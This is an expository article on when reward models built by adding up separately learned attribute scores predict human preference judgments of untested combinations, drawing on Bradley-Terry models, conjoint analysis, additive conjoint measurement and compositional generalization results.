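# When preferences learned one attribute at a time predict judgments of new combinations

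## The question, the terms and one worked example

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response, usually a language model's answer to a prompt, one number estimating how highly people would judge it. Developers train it on judgments by people or by another AI system, and then often train the language model itself to score highly. This second training step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

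People usually like or dislike an answer for several reasons. It may be correct but rude, or clear but far too long. A developer can therefore build a reward model from separate scorers, such as one for correctness and one for tone, and add up their scores. Each scorer is easier to check than a single overall score. But the sum also scores answers with combinations of properties that no judge has seen. The question is when judges would agree with those scores, since nothing guarantees that they will.

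### Scores from comparisons

Preference data mostly come in pairs. Someone reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a model of paired comparison that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the form that Lambert gives, every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks a over b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If we write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

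P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The r's are the rewards. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 4 wins about 98% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

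To fit the model, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected response scores higher and close to zero when the chosen one scores much higher. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the data do not fully determine the reward outside the region they cover.

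The formula is old but still in everyday use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, describes two kinds of Bradley-Terry model. The first scores each response separately, while the second takes both responses together and predicts only which one wins. The developers used the first kind to guide training, and it is also the kind that can be built from attribute scores.

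A reward model could predict its judges perfectly and still reward bad answers, because the judges can be wrong. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Predicting judgments is a more modest aim than identifying good answers, but it is still hard when the combination is new.

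### Attributes, part-worths and interactions

Marketing researchers have faced this problem with products since around 1970, and their terms apply here. An *attribute* is a property on which options differ, and its possible values are its *levels*. A *profile* is one complete option, with a level for every attribute.

Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, illustrate the terms with a study of credit cards. The researchers described a card by 12 attributes, such as annual price (six levels, from $0 to $100) and airport club admission (three levels). The attributes had 35 levels in all, which combine into 186,624 possible cards. Nobody can rate that many, so the researchers drew up 64 profiles, less than 0.04% of the total, and asked each respondent to consider eight. The choice of which profiles to show respondents is the *design* of the study. Nearly all the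 remaining cards were *untested combinations*, meaning that respondents had seen each level somewhere but never all of them together on one card.

To say anything about those cards, the analyst needs a *combination rule*, a function that turns the attribute scores into one overall score. (Researchers who work on *rubrics*, the usually weighted lists of criteria against which a judge checks a response, call this step aggregation.) Most conjoint analysts use the *additive rule*. They give each level of each attribute a *part-worth*, the value it contributes to the judgment of the whole, and add up the part-worths of the levels on a card. All the part-worths share a scale, so the analyst can do this for any card, tested or not. With one level of each attribute as a reference point, 23 part-worths and a baseline fix the value of all 186,624 cards.

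The saving depends on the assumption that no attribute changes the value of another. An *interaction* is the amount by which the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. An interaction strong enough to reverse which level people prefer is a *crossover interaction*. The additive rule also allows *compensation*, in which gains on some attributes make up for a failure on another. For example, a card that few shops accept can still rank first if its insurance is generous enough.

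Even where the additive rule is correct, a poor design can leave the part-worths unknown. If every card with cheap club admission also cost $100 a year and no other card did, no analysis could separate the appeal of the club from the dislike of the price. Statisticians use the term *aliasing* for effects that cannot be separated because they always vary together.

The theory came from mathematical psychology. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when an ordering of combinations lets one measure each attribute's separate contribution. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing in a 1969 working paper and a 1971 journal article. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) recalled the article as a first attempt to explore the technique's use for measuring preferences in marketing research. Luce and Tukey had asked what must hold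 for additive measurement to be possible, whereas marketing researchers mostly assumed the additive form and estimated the part-worths.

### Learning from parts and learning from wholes

Part-worths can be learned in two ways. *Whole-profile learning* infers them from judgments of complete profiles. In the version that Green and colleagues describe, respondents sort cards into ordered groups, then rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take up the option on each card. The analyst estimates the part-worths from these ratings, commonly by regression. The textbook *Applied Conjoint Analysis* likewise describes the theory as decomposing total evaluations into a score for each attribute level.

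*Attribute-wise learning*, by contrast, means learning preferences about each attribute separately and then combining the results. In the version that conjoint analysts call self-explicated, the respondent rates the desirability of each attribute's levels from 0 to 100, then rates how important each attribute is. Hybrid methods also collect some judgments of full profiles.

Ratings of isolated attributes and judgments of whole profiles can both lead to the same additive rule, but only judgments of whole profiles can reveal an interaction, and only if the design includes the profiles in which it would show. A person who is asked how desirable confidence is in an answer has to imagine an answer, probably a correct one, and the analyst doesn't learn what kind of answer the person imagined.

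Reward models built from parts may also be hybrids. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, prompt a language model to score each response on 13 features, including factuality, readability and whether the response is too long. They rescale each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they fit a weight for each feature by logistic regression on choices between whole responses. The result is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the single reward:

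P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(λ₁[r₁(a) − r₁(b)] + … + λ_C[r_C(a) − r_C(b)])

Here r₁ to r_C are the feature scores and the λ's are their weights, so a weight times a score corresponds to a part-worth. The scores come from separate questions, and the weights come from judgments of whole items. Because the form is still additive, no choice of weights can make one feature matter more when another is present, however many comparisons the developer collects.

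### The confident wrong answer

In an invented example of what can go wrong, answers have two attributes, correctness (right or wrong) and wording (confident or hedged). Judges have compared three of the four possible profiles. On the Bradley-Terry scale, they value a hedged wrong answer at 0, a hedged right answer at 4 and a confident right answer at 5. They have not seen a confident wrong answer.

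Being right adds 4 among hedged answers, and confidence adds 1 among right answers. Under the additive rule, confidence also adds 1 among wrong answers, so the predicted score for the untested profile, a confident wrong answer, is 0 + 5 − 4 = 1. Suppose the judges would instead give it −3, because they can see the mistake and resent being misled so confidently.

| Answer | Judges' value | Additive rule |
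|---|---|---|
| Hedged, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged, right | 4 | 4 |
| Confident, right | 5 | 5 |
| Confident, wrong (untested) | −3 | 1 |

Confidence is worth +1 on a right answer and −3 on a wrong one, so the interaction is 1 − (−3) = 4. Starting from correctness gives the same figure, because being right is worth 8 in a confident answer and 4 in a hedged one, and 8 − 4 = 4. The crossover is only in the wording: judges prefer confident wording when the answer is right and hedged wording when it is wrong, but they prefer right answers in either wording. The additive rule predicts that they will choose the confident wrong answer over the hedged wrong one 73% of the time, when they would actually choose it about 5% of the time.

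The error is easy to miss. The additive rule fits the three tested profiles exactly, so the error does not appear in the training data. The rule also orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and reverses only the two wrong answers.

This would hardly matter for a system that always knew the right answer, but it matters for one that is right with probability q and can choose only the wording. Under the additive scores, confident wording averages 5q + 1(1 − q) = 4q + 1 and hedged wording averages 4q, so confident wording scores higher even when the answer is a pure guess. Under the judges' own values, confident wording averages 5q − 3(1 − q) = 8q − 3, which is higher than 4q only if q is above 3/4, so these judges want hedging from any system that is less than 75% sure.

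The −3 belongs to these particular judges. Labelers of the sort that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about, who reward confidence even in a wrong answer, would put the fourth profile above 0, and the additive prediction might then be about right. (As a prediction, that is. The answer would be no better.)

### Three sources of error

The prediction in the example fails because of its *combination rule*, even though the levels are known and each part-worth is accurate where the judges' values revealed it. No adjustment of the weights can repair the rule, because confidence would need a positive part-worth for right answers, where judges prefer confidence to hedging, and a negative one for wrong answers, where they prefer hedging. The rule needs another term. If "right" and "confident" each count as 1 when true and 0 when false, then 4 × right − 3 × confident + 4 × right × confident gives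 all four values. The theory of additive measurement states the exact conditions that determine whether real judges require such terms.

*Wrong weights* can spoil a prediction even when the attributes don't interact. Suppose judges' values for correctness and confidence simply add, making a confident wrong answer worth 1 to them and a hedged right answer worth 4. A developer uses Bradley-Terry to train one scorer on the question "which answer is more correct?" and another on "which answer sounds more confident?". The spread of each set of scores reflects how consistently judges answer that question, not how much they care about the attribute. Because confidence is easy to hear and correctness can be hard to check, the raw scores might be 3 for confidence and 2 for correctness. Adding them would then rank the confident wrong answer (3) above the hedged right one (2), reversing the judges'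 preference. Comparisons of whole answers that trade one attribute against the other can correct this, and fitted weights like those of Go and colleagues use this kind of evidence.

The remaining fault is that a scorer can misread an attribute when it appears in a new combination. If every confident answer in its training data was right, a correctness scorer may have learned to treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness. Suppose it returns 1 for right answers and 0 for hedged wrong ones, but 0.5 for the confident wrong one. With the proper weights, the total is 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, even if the judges are perfectly additive and would say 1. This was much less of a risk for the credit-card researchers, because they printed the price on the card themselves. With text, a person or a model has to judge how correct or polite the response is, and everything else in the response can affect that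 judgment.

These faults need different repairs, so it helps to check for them in order. A developer can first ask people whether the new answers are right and compare their replies with the correctness scores. If the two agree, the developer can then refit the weights on comparisons of whole answers that include the new combinations. Systematic error that remains after both steps suggests that the combination rule is wrong.

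A total can be accurate even when its parts are wrong, because the errors can cancel. If a correctness scorer marked confident mistakes down to −1, the total would be 4 × (−1) + 1 = −3, exactly the judges' value, even though the scorer misread the attribute and the additive rule cannot represent the interaction. Something similar could happen whenever a language model sees the full response while scoring each attribute, as in the method of Go and colleagues. Part of an interaction may enter the attribute scores, and the additive formula would not reveal it.

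## What has to be true of a judge for attribute values to add up

Whether part-worths exist for a judge depends only on how that judge ranks complete profiles, so nobody has to measure correctness or tone beforehand. The theory is called additive conjoint measurement. The economist Gérard Debreu published conditions for an additive ranking in 1960, independently of Luce and Tukey. Tversky (1967) described the task as solving the problems of decomposition and measurement together, by starting with only the order of the joint effects and looking for scales that reproduce it under a chosen combination rule.

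The judge does need a proper ranking. Of any two profiles, he or she must prefer one or find them equally good, and a judge who puts a above b and b above c must put a above c. The additive rule then holds if there are part-worths v such that the judge finds x at least as good as y exactly when

v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ),

where x₁ is the level of profile x on attribute 1, and so on. The cancellation conditions come from adding up inequalities of this kind and crossing out whatever appears on both sides.

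### Single cancellation

Suppose two answers are equally correct and differ only in wording. Correctness adds the same amount to both sums and drops out of the comparison, so the judge's preference between the wordings can't depend on how correct the answers are. *Single cancellation*, also known as independence, is the general requirement that the order of two levels never depends on the levels of the other attributes. The values in this table meet it, since clear beats unclear in both columns and right beats wrong in both rows:

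| Passes | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 1 | 3 |
| Clear | 2 | 6 |

The example of the confident wrong answer does not, because the preferred wording changes from one column to the other:

| Fails | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0 | 4 |
| Confident | −3 | 5 |

In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of the theory for decision analysts, Bouyssou and Pirlot note that nearly everyone in their field accepts independence, although counterexamples are easy to find. For example, most gourmets want red wine with beef but white wine with fish. Someone who likes variety may want pizza today if tomorrow's meal is steak, but steak today if tomorrow's is pizza.

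Many decision analysts blame such failures on badly chosen attributes, and choosing better ones can help. In the confident-wrong example, we could replace wording with calibration, where an answer is calibrated if it is right and confident or wrong and hedged. Judges prefer the calibrated answer both among right answers (5 against 4) and among wrong ones (0 against −3), so the crossover is gone. But nobody can score calibration without knowing whether the answer is right, so the new scorer no longer looks at one attribute alone.

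With three or more attributes, the additive rule also requires independence for groups of attributes. For example, if a correct but rude answer and a polite but wrong one are the same length, a judge's choice between them must not depend on what that length is. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that if independence holds only for single attributes, the judge still has a score for each attribute and a rule for combining them in which a better level always raises the overall score, but that rule need not be a sum.

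### Double cancellation

Two attributes with three levels each can fail to add up even when neither ever changes the preferred level of the other. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, gives two tables of hypothetical scores that differ in a single cell. With accuracy and clarity in place of his unnamed factors, they are:

| Passes | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
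| High accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Medium accuracy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Low accuracy | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

| Fails | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Medium accuracy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Low accuracy | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In both tables, high accuracy with medium clarity (0.70) beats medium accuracy with high clarity (0.65), and medium accuracy with low clarity (0.45) beats low accuracy with medium clarity (0.35). If part-worths exist, we can add these two inequalities:

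high accuracy + medium clarity + medium accuracy + low clarity > medium accuracy + high clarity + low accuracy + medium clarity.

Medium accuracy and medium clarity appear on both sides, so they cancel, and high accuracy with low clarity has to beat low accuracy with high clarity. *Double cancellation* requires this conclusion to hold whenever the two premises do. The conclusion holds in the table that passes (0.50 against 0.40), where part-worths of 0, 4 and 6 for accuracy and 0, 2 and 3 for clarity reproduce the whole ranking, including the tie at 0.50. It is false in the other table (0.50 against 0.55), so no part-worths can reproduce that table's ranking.

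In the failing table, more accuracy and more clarity are always better, so questions about one attribute at a time would never expose the problem. If low accuracy with high clarity were the untested combination, an additive model that fitted the other eight profiles would place it too low.

Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, fixed the order of each attribute's levels, ruled out ties and crossovers, and counted how many of the remaining rankings could come from adding attribute values. All of them can when one attribute has only two levels. When both attributes have three levels, 36 of 42 can, and when both have four, only 6,660 of 24,024 (28%) can. Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) proved in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* that this share tends to zero as the table of combinations grows, provided both attributes have at least three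 levels. These counts treat all rankings as equally likely, and people don't rank at random, but the counts show how much the additive rule requires beyond the absence of crossovers.

Larger tables can also fail to be additive without violating double cancellation. Mallows and Vanderbei found no sum for 167 rankings of a three-by-four table, and eight of those rankings contain no violation of double cancellation. The general test uses two equally long lists of profiles, with each level appearing as often in one list as in the other. Under an additive rule, both lists have the same total. If each profile in one list is paired with a profile in the other, a judge who follows such a rule can't find every profile in the first list at least as good as its partner and at least one strictly better. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that, for a finite set of profiles, an additive rule exists if and only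 if this condition holds for lists of every length. No single maximum length is enough for all tables.

### How trade-offs produce a scale

The theory also describes how to construct the part-worths. Bouyssou and Pirlot use the example of a consultant choosing an office. He would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he would want 88% in return for the same five extra minutes. The steps from 70 to 78 and from 78 to 88 are therefore worth the same to him, although one is 8 points and the other 10. By repeating the question, an analyst can divide the whole attribute into steps of equal value.

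This works only if some level balances the trade exactly, which is roughly what *solvability* means. An attribute measured as a percentage of clients allows this, but one with only two levels, such as right and wrong, usually doesn't. The *Archimedean condition* requires that enough equal steps will pass any level, so no difference in value is infinitely larger than another.

Suppose that both conditions hold and that the judge cares about each attribute. For two attributes, an additive rule then exists exactly when the ranking satisfies single cancellation and the Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation with exact ties in place of preferences. With three or more attributes, the Thomsen condition is unnecessary because independence for groups already implies it. In both cases, the ranking determines the part-worths apart from their zero points and a common unit.

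The analyst never asks how important an attribute is. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider it a common and critical mistake to base weights on judgments of importance, because the proper weight depends on the range of the attribute's levels. Price deserves more weight when it varies from $0 to $100 than when it varies from $0 to $10. The importance ratings in self-explicated conjoint analysis are open to this objection unless the question makes the range clear.

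### Interactions that a change of scale removes

In the table with values 1, 2, 3 and 6, clarity adds 1 to a wrong answer and 3 to a right one, an interaction of 2. The natural logarithms of the four values are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, so clarity adds 0.69 to both answers on the log scale. The interaction disappears because 6 is 2 × 3 and logarithms turn products into sums. A rule that multiplies positive attribute scores therefore ranks answers the same way as a rule that adds their logarithms.

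An interaction is *removable* if some order-preserving rescaling of the overall score makes the attributes add. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a drive of 100 km. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14, so the effect of an extra 10 km/h is constant when measured as speed but not when measured as travel time. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, points out that a limited rating scale can have a similar effect. An answer that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain only 5 points from a better tone, however much the judge likes the improvement.

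No order-preserving rescaling can remove a crossover, because it will keep −3 below 0 and 5 above 4, so confidence will still hurt wrong answers and help right ones. Loftus's argument implies that rescaling can remove any interaction without a crossover in a two-by-two table where each attribute matters at every level of the other. In larger tables, a failure of double cancellation also survives every such rescaling.

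A removable interaction doesn't matter if the scores only have to rank responses. But a Bradley-Terry model also has to predict how often each response wins, which depends on the scale of the scores. If 1, 2, 3 and 6 are the strengths p in the Bradley-Terry formula, the rewards are their logarithms, which add exactly, and judges choose the clear right answer over the unclear right one 67% of the time. If the four numbers are the rewards themselves, judges choose the clear one 95% of the time, and a sum of two part-worths cannot reproduce all the choice rates.

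### The next simplest rules

The scale matters again when the judge or system is unsure which answer it will get. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a standard 1976 book on decisions with several objectives, studied utilities that represent choices between gambles. One coin toss might give either a clear right answer (utility 6) or an unclear wrong one (1), and another either a clear wrong answer (2) or an unclear right one (3). Both offer even odds of being clear and even odds of being right, so someone with additive utilities would be indifferent between them. With these utilities, the averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the judge would prefer the first toss.

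For such cases Keeney and Raiffa used a *multilinear* rule, which adds a product term to the sum. With two attributes it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where all the utilities run from 0 to 1. If we rescale the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 to run from 0 to 1, they become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives u = 0.2 × clear + 0.4 × right + 0.4 × clear × right. The rule follows from *utility independence*, which means that preferences among gambles on one attribute are the same at every level of the other. Clarity may matter three times as much in a right answer as in a wrong one, but it may not start to hurt. A judge with a crossover violates this condition. A product term can still fit the crossover, as it did in the confident-wrong example, but utility independence no longer justifies it.

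*Threshold rules* give credit for some attributes only once another reaches a minimum. If all wrong answers are worth 0, for example, clarity may add 3 to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one. The preference for clarity disappears for wrong answers but doesn't reverse. Rescaling can't remove this interaction, because it would have to make two equal values unequal. Loftus therefore groups such tables, where the lines on a graph touch, with the crossovers. But in a two-by-two table, the interaction becomes removable if a clear wrong answer is worth even 0.01 more than an unclear one. A rule that scores an answer by its worst attribute produces ties in much the same way.

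An additive rule can represent some *vetoes*, which are faults that no merit can offset. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm that could invest in software or in cocaine, and for which no return would make up for the damage that cocaine would do to its image. An additive rule can represent this firm by giving cocaine a part-worth so low that a cocaine project with the best available return still scores below every software project. This works as long as the firm would still rank two cocaine projects by their returns. If the firm considers every cocaine project equally unacceptable, single cancellation fails and the rule needs a threshold.

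For attributes that a profile either has or lacks, a *k-additive* model gives a parameter to every group of up to k attributes and adds the parameters of all the groups that the profile contains. With k = 1 it is the additive rule, and with k = 2 it also includes interactions between pairs. The number of parameters grows quickly. The right-hand column of this table assumes 13 attributes, as many as Go and colleagues have features:

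| Largest group with its own parameter | 4 attributes | 13 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 91 |
| 3 | 14 | 377 |
| All | 15 | 8,191 |

The full model can represent any ranking, so it predicts nothing about an untested combination until the data fix the relevant parameters. In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) include only the groups of attributes needed to explain the observed preferences. In their example, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and having the first three together subtracts 10 points. The additive rule gives a profile with all four attributes 10 points and ranks it first, but its true value is 0, the same as a profile with none. A model with every group of up to three attributes would need 14 parameters to capture this, but five are enough if the analyst knows which group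 to include.

The additive part of their model gives the correct value for 14 of the 16 possible profiles. The two exceptions are the profiles that contain all of the first three attributes. Even a study that tested every pair of attributes would therefore find no interaction if it left out the other two.

### Testing a ranking, and the trouble with noise

Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can replace working through the cancellation conditions by hand. Each preference is a linear inequality in the unknown part-worths, and the program checks whether all the inequalities can hold at once. Mallows and Vanderbei require each profile in the ranking to beat the one below it by at least ε, keep the part-worths between 0 and 1, and make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the program has found part-worths that reproduce the ranking;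 otherwise, none exist. The method also works on incomplete rankings, and it can test whether a particular interaction term would resolve the contradiction if unknowns for that term are added.

A ranking that passes may still not determine the part-worths. Gilbert and colleagues consider someone who judges four attributes one at a time and ranks them from the fourth (best) down to the first (worst). Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. With the first set of values, the first and fourth attributes together are better than the second and third (6 against 5), but with the second set they are worse (6 against 7). Both models are additive, and judgments of single attributes can't distinguish them.

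A failure is hard to interpret because real judges are inconsistent, and a single slip can violate the conditions. Loftus warns in a note that averages from a sample may show a crossover that the population lacks, or hide one that it has. To see how often an additive judge would fail a test by chance, suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the two premises of a double cancellation test have reward differences of 0.5 each. The reward difference in the conclusion must then be 1. If the judge makes each comparison once, independently of the others, the three choices will violate double cancellation about 21% of the time. Loftus counts 16 such tests in a four-by-four table and 100 in a five-by-five table, so an additive judge is likely to fail at least one.

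Taking the majority of 25 repetitions of each comparison would bring the 21% below 2%, but a single test would then require 75 judgments. If the work is spread over many people, majorities can be intransitive even when every individual has a consistent ranking. Errors also affect trade-off questions, which depend on exact indifference, and Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that an error in the first step carries over into many later ones.

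Statisticians have developed tests of whether the underlying choice probabilities, rather than the observed choices, could satisfy the conditions. A developer with less data can compare Bradley-Terry models fitted with and without an interaction term. This comparison uses how often each response wins as well as which one wins more, but it assumes the Bradley-Terry scale. A significant interaction term may therefore reflect a true crossover or an interaction that another scale would remove.

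## Which untested combinations the training data can settle

Even if a judge meets every cancellation condition, a developer may be unable to predict some new profiles, because many sets of part-worths may fit the training data. Suppose for now that the judge is additive and that we know the values of the tested profiles exactly. Whether the data determine an untested profile's value then depends only on which profiles they include, so a developer can work this out before collecting any judgments.

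### Three cells fix the fourth

The calculation starts by writing each profile as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each level that the profile has. This is called one-hot coding. If the four positions stand for right, wrong, confident and hedged, a confident wrong answer is (0, 1, 1, 0), and we can build it from the other three profiles:

(0, 1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 1)

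In words, confident wrong equals hedged wrong plus confident right minus hedged right. The additive rule values each profile by adding the part-worths at its 1s, so the values must satisfy the same equation. The judges' values from the first section give confident wrong a predicted value of 0 + 5 − 4 = 1, the same additive prediction as in that section.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki et al., 2025) defines the *discrete affine hull* of a set of profiles as every profile whose one-hot list is a weighted sum of the one-hot lists in the set, with weights that add up to 1. Weights can be negative, and a profile outside the original set needs at least one negative weight. If an untested profile lies in the hull, its value is the same weighted sum of the observed values.

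Outside the hull, the data don't constrain the new profile's value at all. If the new list is not a weighted sum of the tested ones, some adjustment of the part-worths changes the new total but none of the tested ones. Scaling that adjustment can give the new profile any value. Exact data from an additive judge therefore either determine a new profile's value exactly or leave it unconstrained.

Mahajan and colleagues prove their main theorems for classifiers, which work in the other direction, inferring attributes from an image. They assume that the probability of an image, given its attributes, depends on a sum with one term per attribute. Under this assumption, a suitably adjusted classifier gives the right probabilities for every combination in the hull, but the guarantee can fail outside it. An appendix covers ordinary additive functions, the case that applies to reward models built from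 attribute scores.

"Additive" here has to mean additive on a known scale. If judges had valued only the first three answers in the earlier table of clarity and correctness, at 1, 2 and 3, adding would give 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 for the clear right answer, while adding logarithms would give 2 × 3 / 1 = 6. Both methods fit the three tested values. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) make the corresponding point about models that generate images in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their results still hold after a one-to-one transformation of the sum, provided that the transformation is known and can be undone.

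### When the table falls into pieces

With more than two levels, some new profiles may be in the hull while others are not. In this invented example, the numbers without a question mark come from judges, except for the 5, which follows from them:

| | Neutral | Warm | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 2 | 3 | ? |
| List | 4 | 5 | ? |
| Table | ? | ? | 6 |

A warm list is worth 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. But judges saw tables and humor only together, so their judgments don't show how much of the humorous table's 6 comes from each. If all of it comes from the table format, a neutral table is worth 6 and a humorous paragraph 2. If 1 comes from the format and 5 from the humor, a neutral table is worth 1 and a humorous paragraph 7. Both splits reproduce all four judgments.

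Such gaps are easy to find in a graph that has a point for every level and a line between two points whenever a tested profile contains both levels. Here paragraph, list, neutral and warm are connected, while table and humorous form a separate piece. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Dong and Ma showed in 2022 that additive functions extend to new combinations when this graph is connected. Mahajan and colleagues add that when it isn't connected and there are two attributes, the hull contains every combination of levels within each piece and none that mixes pieces. A single judgment of a humorous list would join the two pieces and settle every remaining combination. A developer who pools two datasets with no formats or tones in common would have this problem however large the datasets were.

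With three or more attributes, a connected drawing no longer guarantees that the training data settle every untested combination. Suppose judges have valued three answers: one wrong, rude and long; one wrong, polite and short; and one right, polite and long. The lines connect all six levels, but there are four unknowns (a baseline and the effects of being right, polite and short) and only three values. The judgments determine the combined effect of being right and polite, but not the separate effect of each.

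Counting the unknowns gives the minimum. For m attributes with d levels each, there is one baseline plus d − 1 differences per attribute, or m(d − 1) + 1 in all. Four attributes with three levels make 81 profiles, and 9 well-chosen ones settle the rest. One way to choose them is to take a baseline profile and change one attribute at a time to each of its other two levels, which gives 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The value of a profile that differs from the baseline on every attribute is then the sum of four tested values minus three times the baseline. (An error of one point in the baseline would put that prediction off by three, so settled does not mean precise.)

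Nine badly chosen profiles can leave most of the table open, for example if two of the attributes never vary. Mahajan and colleagues therefore ask how many randomly drawn profiles are enough. If every profile is equally likely on every draw, the number needed grows no faster than md + d log d, although there are d to the power m profiles. The appendix gives the exact bound: 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) draws settle every profile with probability at least 1 − 1/c. For 12 attributes with three levels each, 846 draws are enough for a 90% chance of settling all 531,441 profiles. The bound is too loose to be useful for small tables. With four such attributes, it gives 366 draws for the same 90% chance, although there are only 81 profiles.

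In real responses, some combinations hardly ever occur, because long answers tend to contain more detail and answers from one model tend to share a tone. A developer can still check the hull of the data at hand, but can't rely on the random guarantee, which assumes that all combinations are equally likely to be drawn.

### Separate training sets have no common unit

Preference data usually consist of choices, which give less information than values do. In the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between rewards matter, so the rewards have no fixed zero. This causes no problem when scores are added, but it matters when a rule multiplies them or applies a threshold. For example, adding 1 to every correctness score changes the product of correctness and clarity more for a clear answer than for an unclear one.

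The rewards also lack a common unit. To see why, let v be how much judges value an answer and s the amount of noise in their choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid([v(a) − v(b)] / s)

The model can learn only the ratio v/s, because doubling all the values and the noise together would leave every probability unchanged. If s is the same for every comparison within a dataset, the ratios between the learned rewards are still right. But two scorers trained on different datasets each have their own s, and how the two values of s compare can't be determined from the choices in those datasets.

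Suppose one dataset contains pairs of answers that differ only by a typo, and judges choose the clean answer 99% of the time. In another, each pair has one right and one wrong answer to a hard question, and judges choose the right one 80% of the time. The reward differences are 4.6 for the missing typo and 1.4 for correctness. Adding the scores predicts that a clean wrong answer will beat a right answer with a typo 96% of the time.

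Hardly any judge would choose that way. Typos are easy to spot, so even a trivial preference shows up in almost every comparison. If the noise in the typo comparisons is a tenth of the noise in the others, the typo counts for only 0.46 on the correctness scale, and the right answer wins 72% of the time. Both accounts fit both datasets perfectly, and a million more comparisons of the same two kinds would not decide between them. Merging the datasets doesn't help either if the noise depends on the kind of pair.

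Comparisons of whole answers, such as the clean wrong answer against the right one with the typo, can correct the weights, as they can for the confidence and correctness scorers in the first section. In a model that weights each scorer, each kind of comparison gives one equation, in which the log-odds of the choice equal the weighted sum of the score differences. Fixing C weights therefore takes at least C kinds of comparison, none of whose equations can be derived from the others. The 13 features of Go and colleagues need at least 13 kinds, and many more judgments than that because the choices are noisy. Some comparisons must set one attribute against another, because pairs in which one answer is better on everything bring back the problem of the typo.

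### Flexible models become additive on new pairs

Many reward models are single networks that read the whole response, and their design doesn't force them to add up attributes. Even so, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, show that a large class of flexible models cannot learn interactions between attributes and apply them to new combinations when there are only two attributes.

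Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory covers *kernel models*, which predict the value of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Each example has a learned weight, and the prediction is the sum of each weight times that example's similarity to the new input. Under certain conditions, kernel models accurately describe how neural networks learn. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share: k₀ if they share none, k₁ if they share one and k₂ if they share both.

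An untested pair shares at most one component with any training example, so k₂ never enters its prediction:

f(new pair) = k₀ × (sum of all weights)
+ (k₁ − k₀) × (sum of weights of examples with the same first component)
+ (k₁ − k₀) × (sum of weights of examples with the same second component)

The first line is a constant, the second depends only on the first component, and the third depends only on the second component. The prediction for a new pair is therefore additive, whatever the judges think. For training pairs, k₂ adds an adjustable term for each pair, so the model can fit any interaction in its training data. That term drops out for new pairs. Such a model would fail to predict the judgments of someone who wants the tone of a reply to match the tone of the question, because the value depends entirely on the match, and a match can't be written as a sum of separate values for each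 tone.

With three or more components, the models can also use what they learned about smaller combinations. They add up a value for every component and for every combination that occurred together in training, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call *conjunction-wise additivity*. For example, if the training data include confident wrong answers, but only short ones, the model can apply the penalty for confident mistakes to a long answer. If no training answer was both wrong and confident, the model has no learned value for that combination to apply.

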